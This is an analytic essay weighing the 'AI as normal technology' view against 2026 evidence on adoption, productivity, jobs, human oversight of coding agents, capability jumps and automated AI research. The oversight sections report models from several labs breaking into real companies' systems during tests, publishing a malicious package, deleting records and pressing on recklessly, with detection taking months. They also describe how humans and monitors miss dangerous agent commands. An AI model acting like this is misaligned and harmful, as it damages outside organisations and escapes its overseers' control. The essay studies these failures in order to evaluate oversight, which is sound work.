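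If "decades" means at least 20 years from 10% to 90%, the odds of use must grow by less than about 25% a year. Among firms, they are growing much faster. At the present pace, half of firms would use AI by the end of 2028 and 90% in 2033, so if "diffusion" meant any use by a firm, the forecast of decades would be failing. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't mean that, and their argument about intensity implies a measure closer to hours. Hours would reach 90% between 2039 and 2045, or 17 to 22 years after ChatGPT, which is about where "decades" starts.

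That gives a usable test. Assisted hours stood at 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If the share takes 20 years to rise from 10% to 90%, the same survey should show about 12% in the second quarter of 2029. A reading of 20% or more would put the share on a path to 90% by 2037, less than 15 years after ChatGPT, and would contradict "decades" for this quantity. A defender could reasonably object that more assisted hours don't amount to a transformed economy, since an hour with a spelling checker is assisted too, but should then name the quantity that would count.

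### Productivity

Time saved links hours of use to output. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick and colleagues ask users how much longer their week's work would have taken without AI. The reported savings equaled 1.4% of all work hours at the end of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures are based on people's guesses about their own work, and a person who saves an hour may not use it to produce more.

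Executives report much smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI*, a 2026 survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 89% saw no effect of AI on productivity over the previous three years, according to the Japanese outlet @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The average effect on sales per employee was 0.29%. They expected an average effect of 1.4% over the next three years, although 60% expected none at their own firm.

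In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared industries and found that those with more AI use had faster productivity growth. The difference was similar in Europe and the United States. They don't claim that AI caused this. Industries that were already improving may have adopted AI first.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known cautious numerical forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years AI could profitably take over tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy and cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. Because the forecast gives a number and a date, it could easily turn out false.

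Whether Acemoglu's forecast holds up depends on whether one believes the executives or the workers. In *High hopes*, Klement rounds the forecast to 0.1% a year and notes that the executives' 0.3% over three years is in line with it. The workers' answers imply a larger gain. According to the business-coaching company Vistage, St. Louis Fed economists calculated that saving 1.6% of hours implies up to 1.3% more output per hour. At that ratio, saving 2.2% of hours implies up to about 1.8% more, which is well over twice Acemoglu's total for the decade, in less than four years. Output per hour isn't the same as total factor productivity, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is large.

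Acemoglu's forecast will also prove too low if the executives are right, since they expect a gain of about 1.7% by the end of 2028, some six years before his decade is up. He based the forecast on experiments with early chatbots. If AI agents can take over three times as many tasks at the same saving, his formula gives 2%. National statistics probably won't settle whether the forecast is right, because productivity growth often changes by a full percentage point from one year to the next, which would hide a gain of 0.07 points a year.

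A gain of 2% in ten years, three times what Acemoglu forecasts, would not count against the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to eventually be as large as electricity's, which were much larger than that. Checking Acemoglu's forecast would therefore test a more pessimistic position than theirs.

### Jobs

More than 90% of the firms in the executive survey reported that AI had not affected employment over the past three years. The surveyed firms expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries, while American employees asked the same question expected a small rise. *Mind the Gap* finds no clear link between an industry's AI use and its employment.

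The dispute is mostly about particular groups of workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for firm-wide shocks. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

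For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to either by 2024, with estimates precise enough to rule out an average effect above 1%.

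Both results could be right. The Danish result is an average over workers of all ages, most of whom already had jobs, so it would barely change if some firms stopped hiring beginners. The American result could partly reflect rising interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom, which came at about the same time and hit young programmers hard. Allowing for shocks to whole firms removes only some of their effect. If the 13% is due to AI, the change is fast by any historical standard, but only for one age group in some occupations.

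Programming is the hardest case for the claim that diffusion is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2026 essay on software engineers that the evidence is already good enough to reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI crosses some threshold of capability. Narayanan told Mounk that the number of employed engineers was still growing, "maybe slightly slower than before". Federal Reserve researchers estimate that this growth is about three percentage points a year slower than it would be without AI. Over five years, that would compound to about 14% fewer engineers than there would otherwise be, so "slightly" may be an understatement, although the shortfall could occur without any layoffs.

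Call centres are adopting AI quickly. Customer support's share of the AI spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. In an earlier study, *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had it with those still waiting. They report that the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%, with most of the gain going to beginners. The study measures what AI does once a firm has it, but can't show how soon other firms will adopt it or whether they will then employ fewer people.

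All of this is consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect jobs to change gradually, and the AI Futures Project expects the upheaval to come after AI research speeds up. A 13% fall across whole occupations, at every age and within three years, would be much harder to reconcile with the normal technology view.

### What adoption says about catastrophe

Slow adoption matters to catastrophic risk only if we make further assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor supply one when they write that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment rather than development. If that is true, then while AI assists 6% of work hours, it can go badly wrong in fewer places, and people have more time to learn from small accidents. But if a dangerous system could do its damage from inside the company that built it, or in the hands of one attacker, it doesn't matter how widely AI has been adopted.

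Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests another possible link between adoption and capability by contrasting self-driving cars, which had to learn from real use, with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. If advanced AI has to learn as the cars did, slow adoption also holds back capability, so adoption figures are indirect evidence about when dangerous systems could arrive. The figures are nearly irrelevant to that timing if AI research is more like chess. Surveys of ordinary firms can't settle which comparison is right, because that depends on how AI research works.

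Such surveys also provide little evidence about the AI companies, where proponents of the superintelligence view expect the decisive change. Evidence about catastrophe would come from how much of their own research those companies have handed to AI, and whether anyone can still check that work.

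## Do people stay in control?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policy. Their argument combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a workable method of keeping control exists. The second is that people will use it. The third is that governments will never have to take extreme steps to make that happen.

Almost no observation could refute the claim that people can keep control of AI. After any failure, a defender can nearly always point to a check that would have prevented it. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that every method fails, including those nobody has invented yet. The claim becomes testable once it is stated with a method and a price, for example that a firm can let an AI agent run its payroll with controls that stop 99% of harmful actions and cost less than a tenth of what the agent saves.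 The price matters because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, oversight can be so expensive that it defeats the purpose of having an agent that works alone.

People could lose control suddenly, if an AI system made major decisions that nobody could stop, or slowly, if they kept the formal power to stop AI systems but no longer understood them well enough to use it. Narayanan warned of something like the slow loss in his July 2026 keynote, calling it "very dangerous" to use agents as black boxes because people would gradually give up control. He also said that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian whether or not the AI was aligned, and that preventing it will take policy, politics and hard work. He acknowledged that the future he hopes for is not guaranteed. These remarks make continued control sound more like a goal than a forecast, but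 the 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute did forecast it, so the forecast is the claim to test.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a usable definition of drastic intervention in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They describe a spectrum on which extraordinary measures have three features: they restrict an activity because of harms that have not yet happened, burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal democratic procedure. They place voluntary testing before release low on the spectrum and call export controls on chips modest. Licensing models, or restricting open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), would be much more extraordinary. The claim that people can stay in control without drastic intervention would fail if control broke down where governments had taken only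 the milder measures. If governments license models and control then holds, nobody will know whether it would have held without licensing.

The claim is also conditional. Narayanan and Kapoor write that policymakers must invest heavily in resilience or "be forced to take extraordinary actions", and they call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. A defender of the claim could therefore blame a future failure on governments that invested too little.

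### Profit, law and supervision

Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to lose money on AI they cannot control. In the keynote, Narayanan said that many companies that rushed to automate with agents are now facing costs and even legal liabilities, for example when an agent deletes live business data. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The measure of reliability includes whether an agent succeeds consistently at the same task, copes with small changes, detects its own failures, and fails in ways that people can repair. He concludes that for now an agent can be general-purpose, automated, or used where mistakes have serious consequences, but not all three at once. If he is right, firms have a good commercial reason to keep a person involved.

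But firms also make money by removing supervision. Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who let an automated check replace human approval submit about 25% more code changes. Keen users may have been more productive anyway, but the appeal to firms is obvious. Firms have a financial reason to keep people in control only where failures cost more than supervision and the firm that skipped supervision pays for them.

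The law could give companies a financial reason to keep people in control. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* questions whether people can oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and adds that emergency switches and rollbacks might not help once an agent has done something irreversible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people must supervise agents while they run. It argues that checking the finished work is not a full substitute, because reviewers miss many errors, and neither is testing before release, because nobody can list everything a flexible agent might do.

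*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that people set limits in advance on what an agent can do, and argues that this can satisfy Article 14. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour external limits of this kind. But the 2026 paper quotes a group of experts who, after a 2025 seminar, described such containment as a research frontier. Their description is difficult to reconcile with the remark in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that control without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard.

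Liability also depends on somebody discovering the incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the European duty to report serious incidents has important gaps, and warns that incidents like those of 2026 could go unreported.

### How closely people supervise agents

The most obvious measure of control is the share of an agent's actions that a person approves. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use agents. The software company Cosmic reports the study's figures for tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or editing a file. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Even at that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones.

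Asking people to approve an AI's actions may give them little control over it. In Anthropic's August data, Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Most requests were probably harmless, so the company also tested whether people would catch dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

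An automated classifier caught 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share to 89.6%. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful with somebody else's code than they would with their own. But the testers caught only 13.6% of the commands, so real users would have to be several times more attentive before their approval provided much protection.

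People do pay attention to larger questions, and users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a mistake in a single command. Many errors are visible only in the commands, which people approve with little scrutiny.

Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. The share of actions that people approve will therefore fall sharply, though harmful actions may become rarer. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call this control, because their essay's account of control includes monitoring that brings in a person only when necessary. A critic could answer that one automated system is now supervising another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring how often oversight detects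 problems and how well people recover from them, which would avoid this argument. Companies could regularly plant dangerous commands, as Anthropic did, and publish the combined share that people and automated checks stopped. If that share fell as models improved, that would count against the normal technology view, even if a person had approved every action.

Agents are also running unsupervised for longer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that in the longest Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that users' habits changed as well as the models. New users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving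 in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Nearly half of the agent activity in the study was software development, where people can usually undo a mistake, so these habits may not carry over to medicine or banking.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that people will spend more of their working time controlling AI. Narayanan compares the future office worker to a crane operator, who leaves the lifting to the machine but decides where the load goes. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with it, half of a normal working week. If directing an agent counts as controlling it, the prediction is coming true for this group.

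The quality of that supervision is less certain. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring more demanding were also more likely to say that they approved code they did not fully understand. People can keep the job of supervising without understanding enough to do it well. The survey is more encouraging about the market mechanism, since customers evidently want control. When developers described what would make them give agents more autonomy, 59% of the answers were requests for limits on what the agent can do, a view of what it is doing, or a way to undo what it has done.

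### The break-ins of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic builds into its products.

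Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and deleted records there. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped once it recognised that they were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from points in the same session. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

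Other developers had similar accidents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026). Google confirmed a case involving three companies (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

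In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for a simulation. By September, it had changed its view and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Mythos 5 barely changed its actions when it was made clearer that its surroundings were real, until the evidence became unambiguous.

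### Contained accidents or early warnings?

A defender of the normal technology view can say that this is how engineers ordinarily learn. Someone misconfigured a test, the damage was limited, and Anthropic published its findings and changed its procedures. It found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. It believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and its newest live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Newer models also do better. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models.

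The case for alarm rests mainly on how long the failures went unnoticed. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no person stepped in. Anthropic did not discover the January incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 until August, after its first search had missed it. Testing before release had not led the company to expect misbehaviour this serious. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, and Anthropic is concerned that a model's biased reasoning can mislead a monitor too. These companies had expertise and good reason to be careful, yet several of them failed within a few months.

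The damage was small, which fits the reassuring reading. The slow detection is harder to reconcile with it, because Narayanan and Kapoor's account of control relies on monitoring that lets people intervene in time. The later models' improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, since they took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and the surroundings in that test were simulated. More facts could show which of the two readings is right.

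| What to find out | Expected if these were contained accidents | Expected if control is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Time between a break-in and its discovery | Falls from months to hours | Stays at weeks or months |
| Harmful actions by successive models in the same test | Keep falling, even when the test looks real | Rise with capability, or fall only when the model recognises a test |
| Break-ins during ordinary use, with safeguards on | Almost none | Several, at different companies |
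| Cost to the developer | Damages, lost customers or stricter contracts | Little or none |
| What outside investigators find | Much the same as the company did | Concealment, or incidents the company missed |

Some of the outside evidence may be available soon. Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to its records and staff for an investigation that will initially last eight weeks.

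The table leaves out the incident rate because it depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The three incidents it found involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. After discovering a fourth incident, Anthropic ran a wider search of about 481 million records of many kinds and found only the same four incidents. They involved seven runs, or one in 69 million. To estimate the chance that a model breaks in when it has an open connection and a task it can't otherwise solve, Anthropic would have to count only the runs that met both conditions, and neither figure is limited to those runs.

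### What a clean record can prove

Nobody has reported a catastrophe from an AI system escaping control. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how reassuring such a record should be, called the *rule of three*. Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of catastrophe and the trials are independent. The probability of no catastrophe in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the record still allows at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

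(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 clean trials, the limit is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1%, 300 clean trials in a row would still happen about 4.9% of the time. That rate would be intolerable for a system that millions of people use, since it would mean about 100 catastrophes in the next 10,000 trials. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million clean trials.

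The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed a catastrophe. That is reasonable for a disaster that kills people, but not for a quiet break-in. If investigators discover only half of all incidents, 300 apparently clean trials are consistent with a rate as high as 2%. The under-reporting that LawAI worries about therefore raises the rate that clean trials can't rule out, and so do missed incidents like the one Anthropic's first search failed to find.

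Copies of the same model aren't independent either. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs of one test, and the model attacked the same company in all four. Counting them as four separate trials would treat one fault as four pieces of evidence. Likewise, a thousand clean runs of a model on nearly identical tasks shouldn't count as a thousand separate trials.

The worst problem is that future systems may differ from those observed. Anthropic's wider search of 481 million records found nothing worse than the four incidents, which by the rule of three would limit the rate of anything worse to about six in a billion. But most of those records presumably come from models that couldn't do serious harm, and none come from the models of 2028. Suppose a tenth of next year's runs use a new kind of system. The 300 clean trials put an upper limit of 1% on the old system's rate but no limit on the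 new system's, so the combined rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

The AI Futures Project makes the same point with a joke by James Mickens about computer security, in which a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Success against weak threats is little evidence that a safeguard would work against a much more capable one. But the project accepts that ordinary controls might work indefinitely if AI never became more capable than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

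Taken too far, this objection would make every safety record worthless, because each new model differs somehow from the last. If models change in small steps, one generation's record is fairly good evidence about the next generation and much weaker evidence about the fifth one after it. If capability can jump, even the next generation is uncertain. A cautious developer could start counting trials again with each major model. To rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000 for a model it will replace after two months, it would need 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 5,000 a day. That is feasible for short tasks, but hardly for 34-hour runs that someone has to check afterwards.

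## Does capability jump?

One model's safety record is good evidence about the next model only if capability rises in small steps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to automate AI research gradually, and in May 2025 they summed up an essay on artificial general intelligence with the line "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". Testing claims like these requires measuring how sudden an advance is.

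### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years early it came. The research group calculates how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the gain over the last record, then subtracts the time that actually passed. In its example, a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention raises it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

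AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of the 38 trends it studied, but it had picked trends that looked likely to contain them, so the share among technologies in general is probably much lower. Nuclear weapons produced a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive, but the group found no clear progress in energy per dollar.

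Between 1984 and 2018, the best chess program never made a sudden gain equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate, although AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports a gain of a little over five years in 2007. Computers still overtook the best human players during that period. Progress without large jumps can therefore leave people far behind, and it is no evidence that AI will stop near the human level.

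### Claude Fable 5.2 on different scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The earlier high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The new model's lead was therefore worth

5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months of progress

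The time since the last record still has to be subtracted. Epoch AI had published results for GPT-6 Astra by 9 October, a month before Fable 5.2 came out, so the discontinuity was about three months at most. Progress was faster than the trend, but not by much.

By AI Impacts' ten-year standard, a single release would have to gain at least 140 points to count as a jump. The two camps disagree about what AI will do within a few years, so a threshold of one year, or 14 points above the trend, would be more useful to them.

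The result also depends on which trend we choose. If the index had been rising by only 7 points a year, the same 5 points would equal nearly nine months of growth. GPT-4 had a record run at the top of the index, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A trend fitted to that run alone would have shown almost no growth, so almost any new record would have looked like a leap of many years. AI Impacts had the same problem with the size of British warships. It found as many as eleven moderate jumps when the expected trend was a straight line or an exponential curve, but none when it was a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential.

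The 14-point trend may not be on quite the same scale as the 174. The trend dates from September, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report, dated 4 November, on moving the index to a new statistical model. Fable 5.2 was released five days later.

The choice of scale matters even more. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or video editing, from start to finish. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the new model and 21.3% for the best of the other models it lists. The table shows this lead in percentage points and in odds of success.

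| Scale | Earlier pace | Fable 5.2's lead | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | 5 points | 4 |
| Remote Labor Index, percentage points | 1.5 points a month | 20 points | 13 |
| Remote Labor Index, odds of success | 25% a month | 2.6 times | 4 |

The same model's result on the same test represents either four months of progress or more than a year, depending on whether it is measured in odds or percentages. Odds are usually the better scale for a trend, because percentages have to flatten out as they approach 100. But a company that buys freelance work cares about percentages, because they show how many projects it could hand to AI, and that number has almost doubled. Both sides therefore need to agree on the scale before the next model comes out.

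### From never to always

Scores on some individual tests rose much faster than the index. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports a score of 79% for Fable 5.2 in November. Part of such a rise can come from how the test is run. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model, when the setup kept the model's private reasoning and condensed older material. The official setup had discarded that reasoning after every action and eventually deleted older actions too.

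ARC-AGI-3 also had no history before March, so nobody can say how many years of earlier progress the rise was worth.

The UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network is a more troubling case. The institute reported on 1 December that GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run. The models ran with their safeguards off, faced no active defenders, and had some extra access at the start because of a setup error, but the jump between generations was still abrupt.

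Gradual improvement can produce results like this when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task of *k* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) uses this formula for agents that buy goods online in six steps, from finding suppliers to checking delivery. The paper applies it to errors in the websites and databases that agents rely on, but it works equally well for an agent's own errors. The table adds a task of fifty steps.

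| Success at each step | Six steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 53% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 74% | 8% |
| 99% | 94% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

An agent whose success rate on each step rises from 90% to 99% goes from almost never finishing the long task to usually finishing it. Learning to retry failed steps might be enough to produce that gain. Ding and Wang's formula assumes that the agent never retries. If it notices each failure and tries that step once more, with the same 90% chance, its success rate per step rises to 99%.

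This probably doesn't explain all of the network result. Suppose the institute ran each model ten times. Ten failures are still plausible for a model that succeeds 26% of the time, and ten successes for one that succeeds 74% of the time. To get from 26% to 74%, the error rate at each step has to fall about 4.5-fold, however many steps there are. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra was available by early October, so the error rate would have had to fall that much in about three months. A likelier explanation is that one hard step blocked the older model every time. The institute says both newer models did original security research. If the network has no easier way in, a model that can't find a new weakness will fail in every run.

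The network result shows that capability thresholds exist in at least one field where attackers could exploit them quickly. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim is about sudden *impacts*. That claim would be false if a model crossed such a threshold and successful attacks on well-defended companies multiplied within a few months of the model becoming widely available.

### The mathematics of 2026

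Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI could far surpass people at "relatively few" real-world cognitive tasks. Since then, AI has solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

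In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s.

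Mathematicians without AI had failed at the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem for decades or longer, and it is hard to see what "far surpass" could mean if proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't qualify. A defender of the claim could point to the human contribution. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, though OpenAI denies having seen it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, so they would count Alpöge's proof as a success for a person using AI, but that comparison favours people by definition.

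The better defence is that mathematics is one field, and an unusual one. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but called this only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. And the models that do best on benchmarks are still unreliable at ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 also fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

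So the claim is weaker but not refuted, mostly because nobody has said how many tasks are "relatively few". One way to settle it would be to draw 100 tasks at random from an official list of work tasks and have judges compare AI's results with those of experts, without knowing which is which. AI would count as far surpassing people at a task if the judges preferred its work nine times out of ten. If that happened for 30 of the 100 tasks, the true share of tasks on the list would probably be between 21% and 39%, and the claim would be false as most people would read it. AI's ability in mathematics would hardly affect the result, because few people prove theorems for a living.

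### Tasks that a machine can mark

Another reason AI got so far in mathematics is that a computer can check a proof. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues distinguish *verifiable* tasks, where success is easy to check, often automatically, from *open-ended* ones, where someone has to judge what is worth trying and whether it worked. AI can make millions of attempts at a verifiable task and keep whatever scores best. This doesn't work for choosing a hypothesis, or for recognising after three days that the approach was a mistake.

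AI research contains both kinds of task. Prime Intellect runs a verifiable one, in which agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They start from a method that needs 3,290 steps, and the latest record claim on the public leaderboard is 2,600. The agents know that a better method exists, and they can tell from the number of steps whether they have found one. Agents have beaten the human baseline. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will speed up such work, but they don't think it will lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress.

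The distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks is useful only if people sort the tasks beforehand. Writing a proof that nobody had found in 160 years would once have seemed about as creative as work can get. If people reclassify a task as verifiable whenever AI masters it, AI will never be credited with an open-ended task. With the tasks sorted in advance, it would count against the view if agents improved as quickly at open-ended research as at verifiable tasks, or if a company achieved explosive progress through verifiable tasks alone. The second result would leave the distinction intact but show that it matters much less than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

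Some evidence already suggests that clear outcomes aren't enough for AI to improve at a task. Epoch AI's board-game benchmark tests whether AI learns from experience. The game has clear outcomes, but leading models failed to improve at it over 30 attempts, even with notes on what they had learned.

### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that no program can grade. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data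 becomes less accurate on new data.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on its own computation, additional credit for experiments and full web access. Researchers from the original teams then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission, scoring them from 1 to 6. They gave the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, both clear rejections.

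The agents did all of the engineering, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had doubted they could. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original researchers' first ideas, but discarded them after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. The agent on the personality question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The AI reviewer that the agents could consult never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

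Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. This agent made the opposite mistake with money, using up its $3,000 in just over two days, but most of the other failures were the same.

The experiment has obvious weaknesses, most of which the team discusses. Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team also couldn't properly test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research.

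The rejections are also weak evidence. The team asked twelve colleagues for predictions, and the median was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept". Someone who held that view of both papers would have put the chance of two rejections at 49% (0.7 × 0.7). A sceptic who gave each paper only a 10% chance of success would have put it at 81%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.65, so a reader who started at even odds would end up at 62% in favour of the sceptic. The same model wrote both papers, so the two failures aren't independent and the true ratio is lower.

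### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. The baseline was a method that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen this method, and they had no internet access.

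Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain over a strong baseline, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower, and most of the advantage disappears when both methods get the same amount of time. Sol also seems to have copied older techniques.

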